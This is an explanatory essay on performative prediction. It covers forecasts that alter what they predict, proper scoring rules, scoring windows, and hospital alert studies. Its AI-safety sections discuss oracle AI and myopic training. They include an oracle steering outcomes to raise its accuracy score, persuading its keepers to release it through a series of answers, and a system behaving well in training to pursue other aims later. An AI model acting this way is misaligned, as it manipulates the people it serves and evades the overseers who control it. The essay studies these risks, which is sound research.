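# Why useful short-horizon predictions are the ones most able to influence their outcomes

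## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and the scoring window

A forecast about people can make the event it predicts more or less likely, because people who learn of it may change their plans. Machine learning researchers call such forecasts *performative predictions*. They matter for AI safety because some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safer by having them answer questions instead of acting on their own. If designers reward such a system only for accuracy about what happens soon after it answers, it has no incentive to steer the distant future, but it can still raise its score by influencing the near-term event it predicts. People consult near-term forecasts largely to act on them, so the most useful forecasts may also be the most able to influence their outcomes.

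Here, a *forecaster* is a person or AI system that reports probabilities for future events. An *outcome* is how the forecast event or quantity turns out. Forecasts affect only some outcomes. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. But a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money.

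The rumour is a *self-fulfilling* forecast because releasing it makes the predicted event more likely. A forecast is *self-defeating* if releasing it makes the predicted event less likely, as in an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026). A navigation system sends drivers leaving a concert onto a small country road because the main road is partly blocked. Enough of them follow the advice that the country road jams and is no longer the fastest way home.

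People sometimes want a forecast to defeat itself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks which dangers lie ahead hopes to prevent them, and so hopes the answer will turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a timely forecast of illness helps doctors prevent it. But a self-defeating forecast can also do harm. In an example from *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes*, a seemingly accurate forecast that a pneumonia patient is at low risk misleads the staff who decide which patients to treat first, and the patient gets worse as a result, which makes the forecast wrong.

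### Writing the reaction down

Let p be the probability that the forecaster reports, and let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster releases p and people react. For the comet, f is constant because the report makes no difference. The *influence* of issuing p instead of p′ is the resulting change in the event's probability, f(p) − f(p′).

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn Merton's bank into a formula. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a bank run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

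f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, the true probability becomes 24.6%, and if it prints 80%, the true probability becomes 82.1%. The three forecasts that come out exactly right are 10%, 60% and 90%. These are *self-consistent* forecasts, also called fixed points, which are still accurate after people have reacted to them, so that f(p) = p. Printing 90% instead of 10% raises the true probability by 80 percentage points, yet either forecast would be accurate on the day. A reader checking the newspaper's record would find nothing wrong with either one, although the choice between them matters a great deal to the bank's depositors.

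A forecast can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling, or self-fulfilling without being self-consistent, though some writers use the terms as synonyms. A correct forecast of the comet is self-consistent but has no influence on the outcome. A forecast of 80% for the bank run pushes people towards withdrawing, which makes it self-fulfilling, but it is still slightly off and so isn't self-consistent.

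A self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the report produce only small changes in the event's probability. At a report of 0 the true probability is at least 0, and at a report of 1 it is at most 1, so the curve of f must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p, at some report from 0 to 1. They meet only once if changing the report always changes the event's probability by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that amount. If people do one thing below some threshold and another above it, f can jump across the diagonal, and there may be no self-consistent forecast.

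Researchers asked whether such forecasts exist long before anyone applied the question to AI. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, credits Merton with coining "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for an initially false belief that makes itself true. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about the price of a commodity, asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of something that reacts to publication. They concluded that it was possible if the reaction was continuous and bounded, as Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. He objects that, in practice, the forecaster must know the whole reaction to find the correct forecast, including how far people will believe it. Armstrong and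 O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered the problem for AI systems that answer questions, and proposed rewarding such a system only for answers that nobody had read. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (Demski, 2019) is a story about a start-up building a machine to predict everything. An intern objects that the machine cannot be a passive observer, because when several predictions would each prove valid, it has to pick one and so influences which outcome occurs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, then gave machine learning a general theory of the problem and the name now in use. They studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has altered, and under what conditions the process stabilizes.

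### Why build a system that only answers

Researchers in the AI branch of this work worry that a very capable system might pursue unintended aims and that its makers might be unable to stop it. One proposed precaution is to build an *oracle*, a system that can act only by answering questions through a single output channel. It could be useful in science or policy while leaving all other actions to people.

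Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Their main fear is that the oracle could talk its keepers into releasing it, and they assume, as a deliberate worst case, that it is arbitrarily intelligent. But an oracle's answers can affect the world without that assumption. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research forum, imagine a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) notes that forecasts of inflation affect what consumers do, forecasts of crime affect where police patrol, and forecasts of death affect who receives medical care.

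One might ask the oracle to choose whichever accurate forecast is better for people. Rubi and Johannes object that it would then need a correct account of what people value, a difficulty that oracles were supposed to avoid. Demski's start-up founder also objects that nobody would trust a forecasting machine whose makers had told it which futures to prefer.

### Rewarding accuracy

Designers need a measure of success to train a forecaster, and the natural one is accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.8 is scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so a training process that maximises reward would use the negative of the Brier score.

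Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, and suppose the report has no effect on it, as with the comet. If the forecaster reports r, its expected penalty is

0.3 (1 − r)² + 0.7 r² = (r − 0.3)² + 0.21.

Reporting 0.3 gives 0.21, while reporting 0.5 or 0.1 gives 0.25. The forecaster does best by reporting its belief of 30%, and the same algebra works for any other belief. This score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that on average it is best when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. There are many others, including the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers train current large language models on the negative of this score.

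The 0.21 in the formula, which equals 0.3 × 0.7, is the penalty that remains for a perfectly honest forecaster because the event is uncertain. As long as the report doesn't affect the event, the forecaster can't change this part and can ignore it. If the report changes the event's probability, neither the 30% nor the 0.21 is fixed, and the proof that honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty no longer holds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, in which a predictor fits the world better, from *steering*, in which it changes the world, and both can lower the measured error.

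### The clock on the score

Whether forecasters can improve their scores by steering outcomes depends partly on timing. The *scoring window* is the time between a forecast and the moment its score becomes final. The *response time* is the time from the forecast's release until people's reaction to it begins to change the outcome. If the response time is shorter than the scoring window, at least some of the reaction can affect the score; otherwise, the reaction comes too late.

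Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with a one-week scoring window. Users ask an oracle which company's stock, from a fixed list, will perform best over the coming week. The oracle names one, the users act on the answer, and at the end of the week they compare the stocks and reward the oracle according to how well its choice did. Investors can bid up a price well within that time.

The two authors insist that the reward in such a design be *episodic*, meaning that it should depend only on the oracle's current answer and not on the state of the world after many later questions. A system rewarded over many questions might give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together bring about its release. Episodic reward is a case of *myopic training*, which rewards a system only for results within the current short episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post by AI safety researchers,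 gives the example of a button that adds 1 point in the present episode and subtracts 10 in the next. A myopic system presses it. A system that refrains is giving up reward now for more later, as a system would if it behaved well in training in order to pursue other aims afterwards.

For a forecaster, an episode is usually one question and its score. Myopic training removes the reward for giving a poor answer today to make next month's questions easier, but not the reward for influencing the outcome of today's question. In the stock example, the answer, the buying and the reward all fall in the same episode, so a perfectly myopic oracle can be rewarded for naming a stock that its readers will then push up. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this, and say that the worst questions to ask this type of oracle are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

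Two things could weaken the link between this reward and a trained system's behaviour. First, myopic training does not guarantee a myopic system. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the training from the reasoning it produces, and acknowledges that nobody has a precise account of that reasoning. A system might care about later episodes anyway, which would make it less safe. Second, a system might never exploit the reward, which would make it safer. Rubi and Johannes observe that a forecaster trained on historical records has seen no case in which its own forecast affected the result, and they consider it unclear how it would behave once people start reading its forecasts. Hudson thinks a model could come to exploit the reward in several ways. It might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or economic competition might select for models whose forecasts happen to move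 events in their favour.

### An intensive care unit

A hospital example, slightly adapted from Hudson, combines these ideas. An intensive care unit has a forecaster that reports each patient's risk of death. Staff give extra care to every patient whose forecast risk is over 70%; a forecast of exactly 70% does not trigger it. For one type of patient, the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Suppose the forecaster has both figures and the staff's rule, while the staff have only the forecast.

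The outcome is whether the patient dies. The response time is the time staff need to begin extra care after reading the forecast, and the scoring window closes when the unit records death or survival. A forecast's *usefulness* is how much it improves the results of the user's decisions, which for this unit means fewer deaths among its patients.

The example is simplified, but prognostic models in real intensive care units face both kinds of feedback. The medical review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a pessimistic forecast can reinforce itself, and how a successful treatment can appear in the records as an error by the model. A hospital that judged its model by those records alone would give it a lower score for patients it had helped to save.

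## Why a useful forecast is acted on, and when the action reaches the outcome

The forecaster in the intensive care unit is useful because staff treat some patients differently after reading its reports, and those changes in treatment also influence who dies. A frost warning, by contrast, can save a farmer's crop without making the night any warmer, so a useful forecast does not always influence the event it predicts. It does so only when the actions people take after reading it affect that event before the forecast's score is final.

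### What a forecast is worth to its user

Ronald Howard, a founder of the field of decision analysis, set out the standard way of valuing information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A forecast is worth the expected result of the best decision the user can make with it, minus the expected result of the best decision the user can make without it:

value = E[ maxₐ E(u | a, report) ] − maxₐ E(u | a).

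Here a is the user's action and u measures how well things turn out for the user. The outer average in the first term runs over all the reports the forecaster might issue, because the user has to judge the forecast's value before seeing it. If every possible report would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the forecast has no value to that user, however accurate it is. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value", which Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote at the start of *Decisions, decisions…!*, a short article on the value of weather forecasts.

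Suppose a frost would destroy fruit worth 100, and the grower can save all of it by running heaters for the night at a cost of 10. Frost comes on 8% of spring nights. Without a forecast, the grower never heats, because heating every night costs 10 a night and never heating costs 8 a night on average. Suppose an accurate forecaster then gives a 62% chance of frost on one night in ten and a 2% chance on the others. The grower heats only on the 62% nights. Averaged over all nights, the heating costs 1 and frost on the unheated nights costs 1.8. The total is 2.8 instead of 8, so the forecast is worth 5.2 a night. A perfect forecast would be worth 7.2 a night, since the grower would heat only on the 8% of nights with frost.

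Palmer and Richardson give the general rule. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, the user should take it whenever the probability exceeds C/L, which for this grower is 10%. A forecaster that gave 7% on half the nights and 9% on the other half would be slightly more accurate than one that always gave the long-run average of 8%, but it would be worth nothing to the grower because it would never cross the threshold. The better forecaster would be worth nothing to a neighbour whose heaters cost 70, because 62% is below that neighbour's threshold of 70%. Palmer and Richardson found the same pattern in real forecasts of rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014, made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre's single high-resolution forecast was worthless to users with very high or very low ratios of cost to loss. Its *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts that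 together yield a probability, was valuable to a much wider range of users.

They also cite a result of Murphy's that ties usefulness to the Brier score. The average value of a forecast to users with every ratio of cost to loss from 0 to 1 equals a standard measure of skill based on that score. A little algebra shows why the two are related. Let each user stand to lose 1, let r be the report and q the true probability, and let the users' precaution costs c be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Users with c below r take the precaution and pay c. The others lose q on average. The average bill is

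r²/2 + (1 − r) q = ½ × (expected Brier penalty) + ½ q,

because the expected Brier penalty is q (1 − r)² + (1 − q) r². If the report can't change q, a forecaster can lower the users' bill only by lowering its Brier penalty, so rewarding accuracy also rewards usefulness. If the report can change q, the users care about both halves of the bill, while the score covers only one of them.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

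Howard's formula doesn't specify how an action helps the user. The grower's heaters protect the fruit but don't change the weather, while extra care in the hospital makes death less likely. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues explain the difference in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) with two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, and only needs to know how likely rain is.

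Let X be the action, Y the outcome and π(X, Y) the payoff. The effect of a little more of the action on the payoff is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the action's value at a given level of rain. This value depends on how much it will rain, so the decision requires a prediction. The second term is the action's effect on the rain, multiplied by the value of rain. The second term is zero for an umbrella because it doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for a rain dance because its only value is the rain it could bring.

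A forecast adds one more link, since it can affect the outcome only if it first affects what somebody does. For a small change in the report,

influence = (change in action caused by the report) × (change in the event's probability caused by the action).

A forecast that is useful to its readers must change what they do for at least some of its possible reports. Whether it also influences the outcome depends on whether their actions affect that outcome, and usefulness alone implies nothing about this.

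Rain forecasts and earthquake early warnings are useful even though their second factor is zero. Instruments near the start of an earthquake detect its first waves, and an alert can reach people farther away some seconds before the strong shaking does. Trains can brake and people can take cover, but the ground shakes just as hard. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists weather prediction among the fields where feedback from forecasts is less common. A forecaster's influence depends, though, on which quantity is scored. An earthquake warning has no influence on the strength of the shaking, but it would have a great deal on the number of people injured, because people who take cover are less likely to get hurt.

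Medical decisions can contain both terms, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to separate them in their study of 98,090 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards, and a forecast of death can identify such patients in advance. Among patients whose data were not used to train the model, 24% of those ranked in the riskiest tenth died between one and twelve months after surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that operating instead on eligible patients at lower risk would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. With those deaths included, the model would have been predicting partly how long patients had to live and partly the effect of the surgeon's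 decision.

An action can also protect the person who takes it, as an umbrella does, and still change the event. A depositor who withdraws savings as a precaution can correctly assume that one withdrawal won't make the bank fail, but a published forecast can still decide whether it fails by leading thousands of depositors to withdraw. A lender that charges risky applicants a higher rate is protecting itself against default, but the higher rate makes default more likely. So asking whether users intend to change the event, or whether any one of them could, isn't enough to tell whether a forecast will affect it.

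A forecast can influence its outcome without anyone believing it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper stories about scientific articles will appear. Editors run stories about the prediction because they think it will interest their readers, without considering whether it is right, and those stories bring the total up to the predicted number. Although this would raise the prediction's accuracy score, Harel argues that philosophers should set such cases apart because nobody acted on a belief about what would happen.

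### From release to score

A forecast that people act on passes through six stages: the forecaster releases it, somebody reads it, they decide what to do, they act, the action takes effect, and the event resolves. The action can change the forecast's score only if it starts to take effect before the scoring window closes.

Suppose the hospital's forecaster reports at 8:00 the risk that a patient will die within 24 hours. A nurse reads the report at 8:30, a doctor orders extra care at 9:00, the team begins it at 10:00, and the patient's risk starts to fall at noon. The response time is four hours and the scoring window is 24, so the care can change the score. If the report covered only the next two hours, the window would close at 10:00, before the care could affect the score. Staff couldn't use that report to save anyone within the two hours, though they might still take it as a warning about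 the rest of the day.

Slower reactions follow the same rule. In an example from the philosopher Roger Buck that Harel discusses, an economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in price. Growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the surplus never appears, and the price may even rise a little. Growers can't take back a crop they have already harvested, so switching land can change the supply and price after the next harvest but not next week. But growers who expected a better price later might hold back stored grain, which would move next week's price too. The relevant response time is therefore that of the fastest reaction large enough to matter.

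Buck called a forecast reflexive if it affected whether it came true, but only when something about its publication or consequences was abnormal or unexpected. That condition would exclude the hospital case, where everybody expects and wants the forecast to change what happens. A designer who worries about incentives has no reason to exclude it, because a planned reaction by staff changes the score just as much as an unexpected one.

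A forecast can fail to influence its outcome at any stage. Nobody may read it, or its readers may lack the authority or equipment to respond. Readers may also hold off if they doubt that the number will last. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, makes this argument about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a public probability. After the US presidential debate of June 2024, the price of a contract on a Trump victory jumped by 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it had started. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it also jumped by 11 points, and it stayed there. Nechepurenko concludes that the July price was much more able to influence donors, journalists and party leaders, but infers this from trading data and a rough index built on them, without measuring what any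 of those people did.

### Preventing, preparing and reading signs

Whether a useful forecast can change its own score depends on how it helps. Let q₀ be the probability of some harm if the user does nothing, q₁ the probability if the user acts, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of acting. An action that helps only by making the harm less likely gains the user

(q₀ − q₁) L − C

on average. The difference q₀ − q₁ is also the size of the forecast's influence, if one report triggers the action and another doesn't. In the intensive care unit it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. For a given loss and cost, the forecasts that help such users most are exactly those with the most influence. The timing condition is the same as well, because an action that comes too late to change the event within the window is also too late to avert the harm. Nobody could make this kind of forecast harmless to its own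 score, whether by slowing the response or by shortening the window, without making it useless for prevention.

Public services use many forecasts of this type. Hospitals forecast which discharged patients are likely to return soon, and follow up with those at high risk to prevent this. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of an employment service that forecasts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Caseworkers use the scores to assign places on training courses. The paper stresses that the purpose of such forecasts is to affect the outcome.

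If preparation is enough, a forecast can be useful without influencing its outcome. A user whose preparation saves a share s of the loss gains s q₀ L − C, while the probability of the event stays at q₀. With q₀ = 0.9, a preparation that saves seven-ninths of the loss gains 0.7 L − C, the same as the extra care in the hospital. Millner and Heyen (2017), in *Valuing Predictability*, describe the head of a disaster relief organisation who reads on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the US coast on Friday. She starts sending supplies towards the likely landing place and changes her plans as new forecasts arrive each day. The forecasts are useful only if she has time to respond before Friday, but moving supplies doesn't affect the storm's position, so it can't change the forecaster's score for predicting it.

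A forecast can also be useful because the event it covers is a sign of something later. Suppose health officials ask how many people will test positive for a new infection over the next three days. Most of those people have already caught it, so restrictions imposed today can't change the count much. But knowing the likely count helps officials judge how large the outbreak will be in a month, and they can act on that. Because the forecaster is scored after three days and most of the effect of the officials' action comes later, the forecast can matter a great deal and still have almost no influence on its score. It can still have some influence, because actions often change a measurement faster than they change the thing being measured. For example, officials alarmed by a high forecast might order more testing, which would raise the count within a day.

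Many forecasts serve several of these purposes at once. After a flood warning, a town's residents can carry furniture upstairs while dam operators lower the reservoir upstream. Both responses make the warning useful, but only the operators' response affects whether the river floods. Removing the warning's influence on the flood would mean withholding it from the operators, and the usefulness lost would depend on how much of the benefit came through them.

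### Which near-term questions people ask

Some useful forecasts influence their outcomes and others don't, so the claim that usefulness and influence go together at short range also depends on which questions people ask. People can't change most events that will resolve within a day, and they can't prepare for many of them. A forecast of an event they can neither change nor prepare for doesn't affect any decision, so by Howard's formula it is worth nothing. People with decisions to make will tend to skip those questions and ask the ones they can still do something about. A larger share of the forecasts they consult can therefore affect their own outcomes than is true of short-range forecasts in general.

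Suppose a company could ask a forecaster 1,000 questions that all resolve within a day. The company could change the outcome in time for 100 of them, could only prepare for another 200, and could do neither for the remaining 700. Staff ask half of each group they can act on and one in twenty of the rest, which comes to 50, 100 and 35 questions, or 185 in total. The company can change the outcomes of 27% of the questions staff ask, compared with 10% of the full list.

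The numbers in this example are invented. Selection makes influence much more common among the forecasts people ask for than among short-range forecasts in general, but nearly three quarters of the requested forecasts in the example still have no influence. The share with influence would be higher for a hospital, where much of the work is prevention, and lower for a shipping company that mainly asks about the weather.

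A forecast can belong to the risky group even when it changes no one's plans, because its influence depends on what other reports would have led people to do. When the hospital's forecaster reports a low risk, staff carry on as usual, but a report over 70% would have triggered extra care. A forecaster whose reports people rely on could trigger such a change for any patient, including those for whom the honest report changes nothing.

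Economic theory gives some support to the idea that near-term forecasts are especially worth consulting. Millner and Heyen model a decision-maker who has to keep adapting to changing conditions, and for whom doubling the size of a change of plan more than doubles its cost. In every period, the decision-maker receives forecasts for all future periods, and the accuracy of each depends on how far ahead the period is. If changing plans costs little, or if the decision-maker cares little about the future, a small gain in accuracy is worth most for the next period and less for each later period. If the decision-maker is patient and changes are expensive, the most valuable forecast is for more than one period ahead, but often not much more. Millner and Heyen apply the model to 45 years of progress in forecasting the paths of Atlantic hurricanes. Errors fell most for forecasts several days ahead,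 but for many users most of the gain in value came from the smaller improvements at short and medium range.

In that model the user can never change the conditions being forecast, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the rain. The model therefore supports the claim that short-range forecasts are useful, but has no bearing on whether they are influential. However, the users who gain most from short-range accuracy are those who can change course easily, and they can often do so quickly too. If these users were dealing with something they could affect, such as a price, a queue or a patient, they would be the ones who reacted before the forecast was scored.

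A forecast can come too late to help with prevention or preparation. According to a study of infectious disease warnings quoted by Millner and Heyen, the most specific warnings come from detecting early cases, when little time is left to respond. The shortest useful lead time is the time the user needs to finish acting. For prevention, this is also the shortest lead time at which a forecast can influence the outcome.

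People also read forecasts for reasons other than making decisions. Many follow election forecasts or football odds out of curiosity. These readers weaken the selection toward events that people can affect, but they don't remove it as long as people with decisions to make ask about such events more often. A direct test would need records of which forecasts people consulted and which they passed over, and an independent judgement of what they could have done about each event.

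### A longer window leaves time for more reactions

One might object that more time gives readers more influence over an outcome, not less, because they can do anything in a month that they can do in a day, and much more. Dam operators can lower a reservoir overnight, but with a year's notice engineers could raise the banks. Growers who can't change next week's wheat supply can change next year's. For the same forecaster, readers and subject, a longer scoring window therefore usually allows more influence on the score.

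The objection is correct, and it rules out the claim that useful short-range forecasts are more open to influence than long-range forecasts in general. If anything they are less open, since people have at least some control over most events ten years away. Selection supports a narrower claim, that the short-range forecasts people use are more open to influence than the other short-range forecasts they could have asked for. A short window leaves no time for slow reactions and does not itself create the influence. The question is what share of the forecasts people still find useful depends on fast reactions.

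Selection can also raise the share of questions open to influence by a larger factor at short range. In the company example, it raised the share from 10% to 27%, nearly threefold. If 80% of questions about the next ten years were already open to influence, selection could raise the share by at most a quarter. So learning that someone wants a forecast for tomorrow is good evidence that somebody can influence the outcome, but the same request about the next decade adds little to what one would have assumed anyway.

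Prevention happens over long windows too. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that forecast which high-school students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. The window can be years long, and the forecast is both useful and influential because schools can act on it. Over short windows, forecasts on many other questions aren't useful because nobody can act on them in time.

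A forecast doesn't always have more effect when people have more time to react to it. People who receive a ten-year forecast know that newer ones will replace it, and may wait for them. The relief organiser does this on a small scale when she makes only initial plans on Sunday. By the time a long-range question resolves, the first forecast may have affected the outcome less than the last few did. Influence therefore may not grow steadily with the window, but this doesn't suggest that shortening the window for the same question would increase it.

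The start of a window also matters. Closing a window early removes slow effects from the score, and opening it late can remove fast ones. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues ignored deaths in the first month after joint replacement to avoid counting the immediate harm from surgery. If they had counted only that month, they would have kept the deaths that surgery was most likely to have caused. The same problem arises when a forecaster's readers react within hours, because a window that closes after a day still contains most of what they do.

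### Reactions that build up or fade

The function f(p) from the bank example gives the event's probability after people have reacted, but not how long the reaction takes. The basic theory of performative prediction makes a similar simplification. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it has no memory, so the world responds to each new model as if no model had been used before. To work out how much of a reaction falls within a scoring window, we need to describe how the reaction develops over time.

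Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, supplied one. In their framework the response depends on the current state of the population as well as on the model in use. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) states the rule in one line as

Dₜ₊₁ = T(Dₜ, h),

where Dₜ is the distribution of data at step t, which describes the population at that time, h is the model and T is the rule that turns the present state into the next one. Because today's state is an input, yesterday's forecasts can still be working through the population when today's appear.

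Suppose 10% of drivers would normally fill their tanks early, and a published forecast of a fuel shortage would eventually raise that to 60% if it stayed in the news. Each day, the share moves one fifth of the remaining distance to 60%, reaching 20% after one day, about 34% after three days and about 55% after ten. The forecast's full effect is 50 percentage points, but a score settled after one day would reflect only 10 of them, and one settled after ten days would reflect about 45. In this example, shortening the window reduces the influence gradually, with no cutoff at which it disappears.

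People also react to forecasts at different speeds. Brown and his co-authors studied, in theory and by experiment, groups that differ in how quickly they acquire the information and resources they need to respond. Professional traders may act on a forecast within minutes, while households take weeks. A score settled after a day would then reflect the traders' reaction and almost none of the households'. That one-day window may exclude very little of the forecast's influence if the traders are few but move a lot of money, as in a stock market, but it may exclude nearly all of it if most of the effect depends on households.

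Their theorems concern repeated retraining rather than a single forecast and its score. They give conditions under which developers who keep retraining a model will reach a state where neither the model nor the population changes any further, and they show that this state is close to the best available. The conditions limit how strongly and how abruptly people may respond. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), the original work assumed that responses decayed geometrically. The newer paper drops that assumption and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of models, as they might for a recommendation system whose users have been shaped by years of suggestions. A designer choosing a scoring window can't be so general, because the choice depends on how quickly a particular group of readers responds.

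When a reaction to a forecast fades, a longer window can reduce the forecast's influence, depending on how the question is worded. If the question is whether a price will pass some level at any time this week, a brief jump past it on Monday settles the answer, and extending the window can't undo that. If the question is about the price at Friday's close, a jump that has reversed by Monday evening makes little difference. The market price that rose 11 points after the presidential debate soon lost most of the gain, and a price that traders pushed up in response to a forecast could reverse in the same way. A forecaster scored one hour later would get credit for nearly the whole movement, but one scored four hours later would get credit for very little of it. For questions about a level at a fixed moment, then, longer windows don't always allow more influence, and a designer who shortened the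 window to reduce influence might increase it.

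## Measured cases of forecasts acted on within hours or days

To measure a forecast's influence, researchers have to compare what happened after people saw it with what would have happened if they hadn't. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which issue thousands of alerts and record what happens to each patient. Some also comes from elections, road traffic and natural hazards.

### A sepsis alert

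Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

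According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians who used TREWS, staff entered an evaluation for 53% of alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Restricting the analysis to patients who had not yet received antibiotics matters because a model's predictions can reflect what staff already suspect. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used rival. Its reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, but only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If the doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert may be accurate but come too late to change much.

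Adams and colleagues did not assign patients to fast or slow confirmation at random, and a ward with enough staff may confirm alerts faster and also give better care in other ways. Timing can also bias the result. A patient who dies two hours after the alert, before anyone has confirmed it, falls into the slower group, which makes fast confirmation look more protective than it is. Adjusting for illness reduces the first problem only as far as the records capture differences between patients, and it doesn't remove the timing bias.

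The study also measured deaths, while the alert is about sepsis. It therefore shows that acting on the alert may save lives, but not that the alert makes sepsis less common.

### Alerts for cardiac arrest and sudden decline

A newer Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured an event much closer to the one forecast. It tested a system that uses four routine vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. During 2023 the system flagged 2,906 admissions at one hospital. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of them had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other 1,497. Fewer of the patients who received a response died in hospital (1.70% against 2.74%).

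These rates correspond to about 15 arrests in one group and 31 in the other, so a few cases either way would change the result noticeably. The staff's response determined each patient's group, which allows the same biases as in the TREWS study. The hospital's rapid response team, which reviews patients who are getting worse, worked only on weekdays from 07:00 to 18:00. An alert late on a Saturday may have gone unanswered for reasons that also made the patient's other care worse. Park and colleagues adjusted for the day of admission, but a patient admitted on a Tuesday can decline on a Saturday. Some of the authors work for the system's maker, and the researchers registered the trial only after it had ended. Adverse outcomes were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. That fits a benefit from speed, but staff may also have responded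 faster to patients with more treatable problems.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a randomised trial at several hospitals. Several of its researchers also worked on the earlier study. Random assignment would remove that study's main weakness.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarises another recent study, which covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically alerts the rapid response team when a patient enters the highest category. The share of high-risk patients who died fell from 23.1% before the hospitals introduced the system to 18.6% afterwards. The share of hospital stays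 with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as the staff training these hospitals provided as part of the same programme. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such evaluations, describes a study in which Verma and colleagues found lower mortality after a hospital introduced an alert. When they also accounted for changes among comparable patients without the alert, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

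The New Jersey figures also show that the same alert can make one outcome less likely and another more likely. The alerts would have tended to defeat themselves if they had been predicting death, but to fulfil themselves if they had been predicting a call to the rapid response team, because the alert itself summons the team.

### Stronger comparisons

A hospital that alerts staff only when a patient's score exceeds a threshold creates a natural experiment. Patients just above the threshold are nearly as ill as those just below it, but only the first group triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert. That difference approximates f(p) − f(p′), the influence of issuing one report instead of another.

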